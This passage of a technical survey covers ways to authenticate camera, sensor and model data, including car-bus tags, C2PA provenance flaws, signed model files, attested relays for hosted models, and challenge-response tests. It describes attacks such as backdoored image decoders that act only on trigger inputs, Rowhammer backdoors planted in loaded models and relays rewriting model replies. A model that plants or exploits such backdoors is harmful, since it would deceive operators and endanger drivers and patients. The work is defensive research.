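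Older car networks carry very short messages, so AUTOSAR defines profiles with shortened tags, which an attacker can try to guess. With a counter, the correct tag changes for every message, so each guess at a 24-bit tag has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of succeeding, regardless of earlier failures. Without a counter, the correct tag for a given message stays the same, so the attacker can try each possibility in order.

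| Tag | Counter | Average time to guess at 20 attempts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits (Profile 1) | 8 bits sent | 9.7 days |
| 24 bits (Profile 2) | None | 4.9 days |
| 28 bits (Profile 3) | 4 of 64 bits sent | 155 days |
| 64 bits, which AUTOSAR says NIST considers sufficient | Any | About 29 billion years |

An attacker can succeed well before these average times, with about a 10% chance of success against Profile 1 within the first day. If the receiver retries by testing each message against four counter values, a lucky match becomes four times as likely. Profile 2 gives no protection against replay, and AUTOSAR restricts it to systems without a synchronised counter.

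Guessing a tag correctly gets only one message accepted, which could be serious if that message is a command to brake. But Peri and Wool estimate that a false stop sign has to stay in view for at least 52 consecutive frames, so even with only one 24-bit tag per frame, the attacker would have to guess correctly 52 times in a row.

Bandwidth is a minor obstacle to authenticating sensor data. Managing keys is a bigger one, because a factory has to install a secret in every sensor and a garage that replaces a camera has to pair the new one with the car. Tags can also add delay. If one tag covers a whole frame, the receiver cannot check it until the last packet arrives, so software that normally starts processing the top rows before then has to wait or be ready to discard its work. Old hardware may be the most expensive obstacle, since a sensor that cannot store a key or compute a tag needs replacing.

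### Standards for cars and industrial cameras

SecOC is a well-established specification, and AUTOSAR published the current version in November 2024. However, Peri and Wool write that carmakers more commonly seem to protect the main vehicle bus with a gateway that filters traffic. If a car does use SecOC, a buyer would need to know whether the manufacturer has switched off an option that lets the receiver accept messages that have failed authentication.

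The MIPI Alliance's camera security framework protects the link from an image sensor to its processor. The two chips first authenticate each other and agree on session keys. The sensor then adds message authentication codes (MACs) to the image data, and the processor checks them. *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework*, written before the specifications came out, contrasts this with MACsec, which protects each network link separately. With MACsec, a device that joins two links handles the data without protection, as a relay does between two TLS connections. MIPI's MACs stay with the data across all the links.

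Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2025), in *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements*, explain that image sensors produce huge amounts of data under strict limits on power and heat. The framework therefore gives designers several choices:

- **Algorithm.** One option suits sensors with limited hardware that send less than about 2 gigabits a second, and only authenticates. A faster one can also encrypt. At 20 frames a second, the camera in the test car sends about 0.38 gigabits of image data.
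- **Frequency of tags.** A sensor can add a tag to each message, each type of data or each frame.
- **Coverage.** Tags can protect the whole frame, part of it or none of it, and the setting can change from one frame to the next.

Authenticating only part of the data saves power but leaves the rest open to forgery. Faking a red light in the test car's video required only 65 of 1,216 rows, so an unprotected band of that height could be enough for the attack.

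MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* dates the framework's specification for protecting image data to April 2024. The specification for protecting commands to the sensor followed in December 2025, according to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*. Protecting commands matters too because an intermediary who can change a camera's settings may not need to forge its pictures. An update planned for 2026 would halve the number of exchanges needed to set up a secure video channel, which suggests that start-up time has been a concern.

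Only members can read the specifications, which limits outside scrutiny. *Securing Camera Data*, by the chip-design company Synopsys, describes the company's product for building the framework into chips. Chipmakers can therefore buy the technology, but the document doesn't show how many cars have it.

The camera in Peri and Wool's test car used GigE Vision, which carries video over ordinary Ethernet without authenticating images or commands. The camera maker's default program did not check frame numbers, but the image toolbox in MATLAB, a technical computing package, reported an error when frames arrived with old numbers. An attacker could defeat that check by renumbering the frames. An operator could send the video through an authenticated tunnel, but the protection would start at the device that creates the tunnel, which may not be the camera.

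### Hospitals and robots

DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, lets hospitals protect connections between machines with TLS and image files with digital signatures. It does not require every system to use either.

An attacker with a tool like CT-GAN, which adds or removes tumours in scans, could alter a scan on the network or in the archive. TLS stops someone on the cable from altering it if both machines check certificates and keep their keys safe. TLS does not help if the attacker controls the archive, which receives the scan in readable form and can send an altered copy over a new TLS connection. A signature from the scanner would still expose the change because it stays with the file. Hospitals do not always use these protections. In 2019, for example, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans that were not encrypted.

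ROS 2, a widely used set of software for building robots, passes camera frames and other data between programs as messages. Its security features can authenticate the programs, encrypt the messages and limit which program may publish which data. Operators must turn these features on and issue the keys. The protection begins when the camera's driver publishes a frame, so a frame altered before then still passes the security checks.

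### C2PA records in cameras

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a specification for signed records that accompany a photograph or video. A record, called a manifest, contains statements such as which device made the picture and when. It also contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The camera signs the manifest, and a certificate links the camera's public key to the manufacturer.

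C2PA began as an industry specification, and *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) lists it as a draft international standard, ISO/DIS 22144. Camera makers have started to adopt it. Digital Camera World's *Canon rolls out C2PA-compliant image verification for professional newsrooms* reports a May 2026 launch in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, initially with two camera models. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still images but not video, so it would not protect a live feed to a classifier. C2PA is more useful where people upload individual pictures, such as photographs of a damaged car for an insurer's software to assess.

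A camera can sign a picture it did not take. In September 2025, Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that he exploited a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, and that the signed file was an exact digital copy of the picture, not a photograph of a screen. He did not need to steal the signing key, because the camera signed the file itself. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon paused its image authenticity service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

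Revocation did not fully solve the problem. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) shows that one of Adobe's checking tools still accepted the forged picture months after the revocation in November 2025. Another tool rejected it, but neither mentioned the revocation. The specification makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons. It also allows only online queries about a certificate, not downloadable lists of revoked ones, although the researchers argue that lists would protect privacy better.

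*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) describes the second failure, which concerns phones. It claims that someone with full control of an Android phone's operating system can make the phone sign arbitrary files as camera photographs. Buchanan published an AI-generated image that he says passes as an unedited picture from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating C2PA's certification programme defines. This is one researcher's account, but the example makes it more than a theoretical objection. He also argues that manufacturers cannot fix hardware weaknesses in phones they have already sold.

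Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses in the specification, which they examined in versions 2.2 to 2.4:

- **Replaceable timestamps.** The signature does not cover the trusted timestamp, so an attacker can swap it for another without detection.
- **Unprotected bytes.** A camera may leave part of a file outside the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro did this with the location, and the researchers changed it without invalidating the signature.
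- **Expiry.** A picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot project passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. A false location, which leaves the pixels intact, matters less to a classifier than a tool that accepts revoked certificates, which could let a completely false picture through.

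### When honest changes break a signature

Cropping, resizing or compressing a picture changes its bytes, so a signature over the original no longer matches. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that recompression invalidates C2PA's hash even when the picture looks the same. Services can instead compare "soft" fingerprints, which stay similar after small changes to the picture, but an attacker may be able to create a different picture with a matching fingerprint.

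In a car or factory, the simplest solution is often to check the picture's signature and then resize the picture on the same trusted computer. This does not work if someone the receiver does not trust has to do the resizing.

C2PA keeps a signed edit history, in which each editor adds a signed manifest that describes the changes and refers to the previous manifest. The receiver can see who claims to have resized the picture, but has to trust that the editor did nothing else. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) criticises this assumption and proposes signatures that remain valid when someone crops the picture. The receiver does not have to trust the person who crops it, but the method supports only some kinds of edit.

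Zero-knowledge proofs can cover more kinds of edit. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a receiver that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Let x be the original picture, s its signature, pk the camera's public key, T a permitted edit and y the edited picture. The editor proves that it knows an x and s such that

Verify(pk, x, s) = true and y = T(x).

Suppose T replaces each block of four pixels with its average. If the original values in a block are 100, 104, 108 and 112, the edited value is 106. The proof shows that the camera signed a picture in which the block's four values average 106, but does not reveal the original values. An intermediary who changed the result to 90 could not produce a valid proof.

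*ZK-IMG* (2022) uses this approach when the original has to stay private, for example because the editor has removed a face. It also suggests passing hidden images to a model for biometric identification. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* applies similar proofs to C2PA's statements about a picture. Its demonstration proves that a photograph was taken within a certain distance of a public landmark without revealing the exact coordinates. This could protect privacy while still signing the location, which the Pixel left unsigned.

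The security of such a proof depends on the choice of T. "Resize to 224 by 224 pixels" gives an intermediary little freedom, whereas "crop anywhere" would let them crop out a pedestrian at the edge of the frame. Producing the proofs also takes a lot of computation, because the editor has to express both the edit and the signature check as equations. A newspaper can wait for a proof of one photograph, but a system that classifies live video has far less time.

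### Signing selected fields of a model's reply

Relays for hosted models cause a similar problem, because an honest relay may rearrange a reply without changing its meaning to the customer's software. For example, it might convert {"label": "routine", "id": 7} to {"id": 7, "label": "routine"}, and a signature over the first would not match the second.

Luo and colleagues addressed this in May 2026 with a system called sign-c, which they designed for agents that carry out a model's instructions. A gateway beside the model reduces each reply c to a standard form κ(c), which contains the model's tool calls, in order, and its reason for stopping. It then signs

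b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩,

where s here identifies the session, t is the turn in the conversation, q is the request and H computes a hash. A small program on the customer's computer rebuilds b from what it sent and received, and rejects the reply if the signature does not match. Including the session and turn prevents a relay from replaying an earlier reply, and including the request prevents it from attaching a genuine reply to a different question.

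The researchers tested several choices of what to sign on 439 pairs of original and tampered replies. Signing too little let altered instructions through, while signing the whole reply made the check reject legitimate replies if a relay reordered even one field. Signing κ(c) caught all the tampering without rejecting any legitimate replies. In a separate test, the system accepted all 694 untampered replies. It added a median delay of 2.97 milliseconds, while the model took about 17.8 seconds to answer.

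These results cover reordered fields and changes in spacing at one relay program. The tests did not include replies that a relay reassembles from a stream or converts between providers' formats, though relays commonly make these legitimate changes too.

The system also does not sign ordinary text. If a clinic's model returns the word "urgent" as plain text, a relay could change it to "routine" and the signature would still match. To prevent this, the clinic would need to have the model return its label in a signed field. It is less clear whether the system protects requests, because the paper defines κ by tool calls and the reason for stopping, and a patient's message contains neither. A separate layer that encrypts and authenticates the message body would protect it, and the relay could still read the model's name and forward the request.

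The customer's program also has to be configured in advance to require signed replies. Otherwise, a relay could remove the signature and the reply would look like one from a provider that does not sign. Luo and colleagues therefore store the provider's key and signing policy in the customer's program. This works only if the customer obtains the program from a source that the relay does not control. A receiver of camera frames must likewise require tags, because if it also accepts untagged frames, an attacker can easily avoid the tags by sending those.

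### Where protection starts and ends

A tag or signature covers only the stretch between its creation and its verification, and the table shows where that lies for each method.

| Method | Where protection starts | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| SecOC | The car computer that sends the message | The car computer that checks it |
| MIPI camera security | The image sensor | The processor that checks the tag |
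| TLS between hospital machines | The sending machine | The next machine |
| Signed DICOM file | The machine that signs the file | The program that checks it |
| ROS 2 security | The program that publishes the data | The program that receives them |
| C2PA | The camera processor or phone app that signs | The program that checks the file |
| sign-c | The gateway beside the model | The program on the customer's computer |

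C2PA cameras usually sign in the main processor, after the picture has travelled from the sensor along an internal wire. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) describes a chip from ETH Zurich that signs inside the sensor. Anyone could compare the recording with a signature in a public register, and the designers say that an attacker would have to tamper physically with the chip. Manufacturers would have to redesign their sensors, but they can add C2PA to some existing cameras with a software update.

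Even this chip would sign a photograph of a screen, because the light did reach the sensor. Sony offers a depth check that can distinguish a real object from a flat picture, but this check is separate from what the signature guarantees. At the receiving end, malware can still alter the pixels after verification.

An intermediary who cannot forge data can still corrupt them. Corrupting one packet in every frame would make a strict receiver discard every frame, and the system would then need a safe response. A car might slow down and pull over. But the thief in Peri and Wool's scenario wants the car to stop, and if it stops whenever its camera data fail authentication, the thief doesn't need to forge a stop sign.

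## Checking the software and models in the pipeline

A valid tag shows that a camera frame reached the receiving computer unchanged, but a driver, a decoder, resizing code and the model still have to process it. A malicious decoder like the one Wang and colleagues trained would turn an authentic image into an adversarial example, so the operator also needs to know that each component is the intended one. Evidence can come from the component's files, the device's record of what it loaded, or the component's behavior.

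### Signing model files

The simplest check is to compare a file's hash with a published value. Changing even one parameter of a model changes its hash. But an attacker who can replace a decoder on a download server can probably also replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature avoids this problem, since the attacker does not have the publisher's private key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tools in April 2025 and named the signature format OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) that June. It works as follows, according to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*:

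1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file that belongs to the model, including settings files.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest, and stores the signature in a separate file.
3. The recipient's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature every time someone uploads the model, deploys it or builds another model from it.

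Publishers have begun to sign their models, but fewer users seem to check the signatures. The chipmaker NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's serving software automatically compares checksums, but customers have to verify the signature in a separate step. IBM signs its Granite models, although IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that checking signatures when a server downloads a model was still a manual task.

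A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign only the model's parameters or the packaged program, not the code that prepares inputs. An attacker could then change how a system resizes or decodes images without invalidating the signature. The OMS format can cover such code too. NVIDIA already uses it to sign whole folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, as its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes.

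### Gaps between the signed file and the running model

Kliukovkin designed automatic signature checks for KServe, a widely used program for running models on servers, and proposed them to its developers. The server would refuse to start if the model's signature were wrong. It would also refuse if the signature were missing, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete it. Computing the file's hash while a 140-gigabyte model downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas reading the file again afterwards to compute it added 53%.

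The proposal also guards against an attacker replacing a decoder with an earlier version that has a known flaw but still carries the publisher's valid signature. The operator can specify the exact hash, or require a particular model name and version as well as a valid signature. However, another program with access to the same storage could still change the files after the check and before the server loads them.

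The model file that runs may also differ from the one the developer signed. Many people use quantised models, which store each parameter in fewer bits to fit on smaller machines, and a third party usually does the conversion. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantised model files. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and confirm that the result was identical.

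The third party could sign the converted file, but this would show only who made it, and someone who added a backdoor during the conversion could sign it too. Repeating the conversion and comparing the files would be better evidence, and it seems feasible. The researchers reproduced seven of eight files from four collections exactly, after working out two missing settings. The survey covered language models, but the same problem would arise with an image classifier converted for a camera's chip.

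### Measured boot and remote attestation

A file signature cannot show a remote operator what a device actually loaded. Measured boot creates a record of this as the device starts. Each program computes the hash of the next one before running it, and a security chip adds the hash to a running value r:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(next program)).

Software can extend r but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If the boot loader starts a tampered operating system, r already includes that system's hash, and the system cannot remove it. Measured boot still lets the device start, whereas secure boot refuses to run software without a valid signature.

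In remote attestation, a server sends the device a fresh random number, and the device's security chip signs that number together with a hash of the software it has measured. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected value. The random number prevents the device from reusing a report from before the tampering. On many systems the measurements stop at the operating system, so the report covers a decoder that loads later only if someone has set up the system to measure it.

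A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor's memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, can protect a whole virtual machine that contains the decoder and classifier. The processor measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

| Check | What it covers | Who signs | Who checks | When |
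|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model signature | The files in the manifest | The publisher | The operator or the serving software | At download or loading |
| Measured boot with attestation | The software measured since start-up | A security chip in the device | A remote server | Whenever the server asks |
| TEE attestation | The software loaded into protected memory | The processor | The customer or operator | Ideally before sending any data |

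### Which check catches a swapped decoder

The answer depends on how the malicious decoder got there.

| What the attacker does | Model signature | Measured boot with attestation | TEE attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the decoder file | Catches it, if the device checks before every load | Catches it, if the measurements include the decoder | Catches it, if the decoder is in the measured software |
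| Installs an old signed version | Misses it, unless the operator requires a specific version or hash | Catches it, if the server no longer accepts the old measurement | The same |
| Gets the supplier to sign a malicious decoder | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Changes the decoder in memory after loading | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, but the TEE keeps other software from making the change |

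All three methods fail against a decoder that was already malicious when the supplier signed it, because the reference they compare it with is malicious too. This applies to the backdoored denoisers described earlier, which the attacker publishes. In one of the purifier experiments, the victim unknowingly created the backdoor by training on altered data, and could then have signed the model in good faith.

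An attacker can alter a model in memory even without malware in the classifier's software. The Rowhammer attack accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used it on an NVIDIA graphics card and reduced the accuracy of models by up to 80%. *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes using the method to plant a backdoor in a model after it has loaded but before it processes any input. The model file on disk doesn't change, so its signature remains valid. An operator could regularly recompute the hash of the parameters in memory, but would miss a change that was made and reversed between checks.

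Attestation also does not show how a measured program behaves once it is running. If the measured software includes a malicious runtime extension like (A)iSpy, the report will list it, but someone still has to recognise it as malicious.

### A relay in attested hardware

Relays for hosted models can read and change every request. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a relay called AEGIS whose operator can do neither. The part that handles requests and replies runs in a TEE, while customer accounts, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary server. It works in four steps:

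1. The operator publishes the source code of the protected part and records its measurement in a public log.
2. The customer reviews the code, rebuilds it, and confirms that the measurement matches.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the customer's computer requests an attestation report. The report must contain the expected measurement, a fresh random number and a hash of the certificate that secures the connection.
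4. If everything matches, the program sends the request. The protected code forwards it unchanged to one of a fixed list of provider addresses.

Including the certificate's hash prevents the operator from showing the customer a genuine report while directing the connection to a different program. The order of the steps also matters, because a customer who checked the report only after sending the request would already have exposed the request.

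The researchers tried four kinds of attack, including altered replies and stolen passwords. All four worked on an ordinary relay and failed on AEGIS. AEGIS also passed requests to the provider unchanged, so it could not add an instruction or swap a picture. Unlike sign-c, which signs a model's replies, AEGIS needs no cooperation from the provider.

For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same code without the TEE added 3.7, so the TEE accounted for 2 milliseconds. Starting a session took another 12. These delays hardly matter when a model takes about a second to answer, but they grow with the size of the request, to 52 milliseconds for 1 megabyte and 183 for 4 megabytes. A frame from Peri and Wool's test car is between those two sizes, so the delay would be longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames. The design therefore suits single pictures better than live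 video.

AEGIS depends on someone reading the code properly. The protected part has only 851 lines, and in a small trial one AI coding agent found eight of ten planted flaws and another found all ten. That is encouraging, but real flaws may be subtler. The relay also cannot convert requests between providers' formats, because doing so would change them. The operator can still block requests and observe their size and timing, which Xie and colleagues warn can reveal parts of a streamed answer. A fraudulent certificate could also let an attacker pose as the provider. The researchers also assume that nobody breaks the TEE hardware.

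### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

That last assumption has become harder to make. In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that place a device between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their device for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for any software on any machine. The researchers ran programs without TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation for graphics cards. A server with a malicious decoder could likewise present a report that lists the genuine decoder.

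Intel and AMD consider attacks that need physical access out of scope, and Intel has indicated that an update cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors. Attestation on these processors is therefore much better evidence when the attacker is a remote intruder than when the attacker owns the machine. The attacks targeted server processors, so they do not show that the security chips in cameras or cars have the same weakness.

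One response is to verify where a machine is. Sakurai (2026) proposes in *TEE Anchor* that an organisation issue a certificate for each processor it manages, so that a customer can reject reports from machines outside the organisation's data centres. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own processors. All these schemes rely on the organisation to keep intruders out, which the hospital in Mirsky and colleagues' test failed to do.

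Guarding the building may not be enough either, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors.

### Known-answer tests

An operator can also test the components' behavior with a known-answer test, which involves sending inputs with known correct outputs through the path and checking whether the results match. This can expose a malicious decoder that has a valid signature, or a model that someone altered in memory.

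The test covers only the path after the point where the input enters. A test picture loaded on the host checks the decoder and the model but not the camera cable. Holding a printed test card in front of the camera checks the whole path, although changes in lighting make the results less exact.

Suppose that a component corrupts a fraction q of inputs at random, and that every corruption changes the output. The probability that n random tests all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching it, this has to be at most 0.05, so

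n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

| Share of inputs corrupted | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small q, the number is close to 3/q. At 30 frames a second, a camera could supply the frames for 299 tests in 10 seconds, but 29,956 tests would take nearly 17 minutes.

When the attacker knew the classifier, Wang and colleagues' decoder changed the label of at least 97% of images, so a single test would probably expose it. Even at the decoder's lowest average success rate, 37.6%, seven tests would be enough, provided that the test images did not already belong to the attacker's chosen class.

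The calculation also assumes that an untampered system always gives the expected output. The operator can come close to this by using the recorded outputs of a trusted copy, including its mistakes, as the reference. If outputs still vary, the operator has to look for an increase in the mismatch rate. For a rise from 2% to 3%, for example, a 95% chance of detecting it with a 5% chance of a false alarm takes about 2,600 tests.

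### Components that act only on chosen inputs

Random testing works poorly against a component that corrupts only inputs containing a trigger or arriving under certain conditions. The formula uses the share of *test* inputs that the component corrupts, and an attacker can make that share practically zero. For instance, a backdoored denoiser could pass a million tests and still corrupt the first picture that contains the attacker's trigger. Xie and colleagues make the same point about relays that alter traffic only when it contains a certain keyword or after a certain number of requests.

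A component could act only on one person's face or only after a certain date, so a trigger need not be an artificial pattern. The component could also recognise the tests if the operator reuses the same pictures or always tests at start-up. Mixing new test pictures into normal traffic at random times makes the tests harder to recognise, but doesn't help the operator guess the trigger.

Another option is to run a second decoder from an independent supplier on the same live data and compare the resulting labels. Because this data includes the inputs the attacker has chosen, a backdoor in only one decoder could show up as a disagreement. This requires extra computation for every frame, and the labels will sometimes differ even when neither decoder has a backdoor.

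## Testing a sensor with random requests

Besides running known-answer tests, a receiver can test live data by requesting a small random change in how the sensor works, then checking that the change appears in the data that arrives. An attacker who plays a recording or sends a prepared picture doesn't know which change to include. Unlike a message authentication code, this test needs no secret key in the sensor, so it can work with existing cameras. It doesn't detect the tampering if the attacker can learn the request and imitate the right response in time.

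### Changing the width of every frame

Peri and Wool built such a test for the camera in their car, to counter the false stop signs described earlier. A separate unit keeps sending the camera commands that set the width of each frame to one of 2ᵇ values, where b is the number of random bits per frame. The possible widths are

W_k = W_max − 2k, for k = 0 to 2ᵇ − 1.

The possible frame widths are spaced two pixels apart because the Bayer colour pattern repeats every two columns. With b = 2, a frame is 1,936, 1,934, 1,932 or 1,930 pixels wide. With b = 3, the picture loses at most 14 columns, which viewers hardly notice.

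The unit compares the width of each arriving frame with the width it requested. Some commands took effect one frame late, so the unit accepts either of the last two requested widths.

If an attacker sends a prepared full frame of the wrong width, the unit raises an alarm. A stripe or patch causes no alarm, because the rest of the frame is genuine and has the right width. But the packets carry the pixels as one long sequence, which the receiver cuts into rows. If the attacker prepared a patch for rows of 1,936 pixels and the receiver cuts rows of 1,934, each row of the patch starts two pixels further along than the row above, a shift of 200 pixels after 100 rows. A sign in the patch spreads out diagonally, and some pixels land where the receiver expects a different colour, which can turn a red sign green. The driving software is then unlikely to recognise it.

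### How long an attacker would have to wait

Let d be the number of frames of delay that the unit tolerates. A prepared full frame triggers an alarm only if its width differs from all d + 1 accepted widths, so the probability of detecting it is

(1 − 1/2ᵇ)^(d+1).

The probability that a patch has the wrong width, and so becomes distorted, is

1 − 1/2ᵇ.

To stop the car, the attacker needs at least 52 successful frames in a row at 20 frames a second. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, Peri and Wool give the expected number of attempts before r consecutive successes as

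1 + p⁻¹ + p⁻² + … + p⁻ʳ.

The standard formula leaves out the initial 1, but a single frame makes no practical difference.

With b = 1, a patch succeeds half the time. For r = 52, the sum is 2⁵³ − 1, or about 9 × 10¹⁵ frames, which would take about 14 million years (Peri and Wool say about 15 million). With d = 1, the unit detects a full frame a quarter of the time, so p is 0.75. The sum is then about 12.6 million frames, which would take just over a week.

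| Random bits per frame | Full frames detected (d = 1) | Average wait, full frames | Patches distorted | Average wait, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 7.3 days | 50% | 14 million years |
| 2 | 56% | 13 billion years | 75% | 4 × 10²² years |
| 3 | 77% | 10²⁴ years | 87.5% | 2 × 10³⁸ years |

Even the one-week figure is too high, because full-frame attempts are not independent. The unit compares frame 10 with requests 9 and 10, and frame 11 with requests 10 and 11, so one lucky request lets two frames through. With this overlap included, the average wait with one bit falls to about 4.7 hours.

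An attacker who sends full frames would also set off many alarms during that wait. If the car responds to the first alarm, the more useful figure is the chance that 52 frames in a row pass. With one bit and shared requests, this is about 1 in 65,000. A failed patch raises no alarm, so an attacker could keep trying patches but would almost certainly never succeed.

### Results from the road

Peri and Wool tested the defence in May and June 2024 on city streets and highways, by day and by night. They recorded 26,232 frames at 5 frames a second. They injected full frames during the drives and added stripes and patches to the recordings afterwards, using 204 pictures of stop signs.

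The unit detected 17% of injected full frames with one bit, 43% with two and 73% with three. Peri and Wool say these results closely match the theory, but with one bit the unit detected a third fewer frames than predicted, and they do not explain the difference. At a 17% detection rate, the average wait would be about an hour even if attempts were independent.

With three bits, the longest run of injected full frames to escape detection was four frames. At 20 frames a second, such a run would show a stop sign for 0.2 seconds, and Peri and Wool put its probability at about 0.2%. The longest runs for stripes and patches were three frames, or 0.15 seconds. These times are extrapolated from slower recordings, in which four frames lasted 0.8 seconds. The three-bit test also included only 1,040 injected full frames, too few to reveal very rare long runs.

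MobileNet, which stood in for the car's driving software, sometimes recognised a distorted sign, mostly when the widths differed by only two pixels. With one bit, every mismatch is two pixels, so this setting is also the weakest against patches.

### What the attacker must not be able to do

These results assume that the attacker cannot read the commands sent to the camera. This is doubtful, because Peri and Wool's own attack tool sends the camera a pause command, and someone in that position could probably read commands too. They acknowledge that an attacker who did so could prepare one picture for each width, only eight with three bits, and send the matching one. The attacker may not even need the commands, because each frame begins with a packet that contains the frame's width. That could leave enough time to choose a matching stripe for rows further down.

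Encrypting the commands would not hide the width in that packet. Peri and Wool say an authenticated connection between camera and computer would be a more comprehensive but much more complex defence. Their method needs no changes to the camera or the computer, and a garage could add it to an existing car.

The results also depend on the attacker being too slow to edit the current frame. A device on the camera cable that briefly holds each frame, like the USB device described earlier, could add a small perturbation to a genuine frame of any width, and the frame would pass. A correct width is evidence that the camera recently produced a frame of that size, but not that the pixels are unedited.

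The receiver could also request changes to other camera settings. Exposure time and gain change the brightness of the whole picture, so a prepared patch might stand out. However, the receiver would have to distinguish the requested change from changes in the scene. Varying the height as well as the width would make full frames harder to forge, but would not distort patches further.

### Switching off a sensor's signal

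PyCRA, first published in 2015, uses random requests to protect active sensors, which emit a signal and measure what comes back. Examples include radar and the magnetic sensors that measure wheel speed. In a simulation of a car braking on ice, a spoofed wheel-speed sensor made the car skid off the road.

Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, describe an extended version. If A(t) is the sensor's normal output signal, PyCRA sends

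B(t) = u(t) · A(t),

where u(t) is usually 1 but drops to 0 at random moments. With nothing to reflect, the returning signal should disappear. If something remains, it must come from an attacker. An attacker who notices the silence can stop transmitting, but no transmitter can stop instantly.

The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade. In one example, it took about 35 milliseconds, while the attacker's took only 2. PyCRA therefore uses a mathematical model to predict the fading signal and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. It raises an alarm if the average squared difference over a short period exceeds a threshold that depends on the normal noise.

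Random requests can also help the sensor recover the true reading. Suppose a wheel sensor receives signals at 50 and 120 hertz, and one is false. During a silence, the signal from the real wheel fades as the model predicts. If the 120-hertz signal lingers, the sensor can ignore it and use the 50-hertz signal.

After each silence, PyCRA can turn its signal back on at reduced strength, A/β, so that noise makes it harder for the attacker to tell when the silence has ended. Shoukry and colleagues show that this multiplies the attacker's delay by β², so the attacker takes nine times as long to notice a signal at a third of its normal strength. The sensor also repeats its tests, giving the attacker more chances to make a revealing mistake, so the probability of detecting the attack grows with the number of tests, as it does with known-answer tests.

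These guarantees do not cover an attacker who intercepts data between the sensor and the receiver. Shoukry and colleagues assume that the attacker can only interfere with the physical signal and has no access to the sensor's hardware, software or network connection. Someone intercepting data on the cable could wait for the genuine output to drop and then send the same drop to the receiver.

A fast attacker can avoid detection even under these assumptions. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) applied PyCRA's method to a drop counter, a medical device that uses infrared light to count drops of fluid, and bypassed it with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. The sensor measures its signal only at intervals, so an attacker who stops transmitting before the next measurement goes undetected. The researchers' institute, KAIST, reports in a summary also titled *Sampling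 Race* that the attacker needed 2.8 microseconds, while the sampling rate in the original PyCRA work left 5 microseconds between measurements.

Measuring more often would catch this attacker, but a faster one could still avoid detection. It would also increase the already considerable computing load, a drawback that *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) notes. The same survey describes a related method that switches the sensor on and off in a secret pattern while a converter reads its output. This method is better suited to detecting interference with the sensor's wiring, because a signal picked up by the wire would not follow the pattern.

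### Random laser pulses

Lidar makers have built similar randomness into their products, originally to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another. Some vary the time between laser pulses. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes this as an effective defence against attackers who try to insert false points, because they need to know when each measurement begins.

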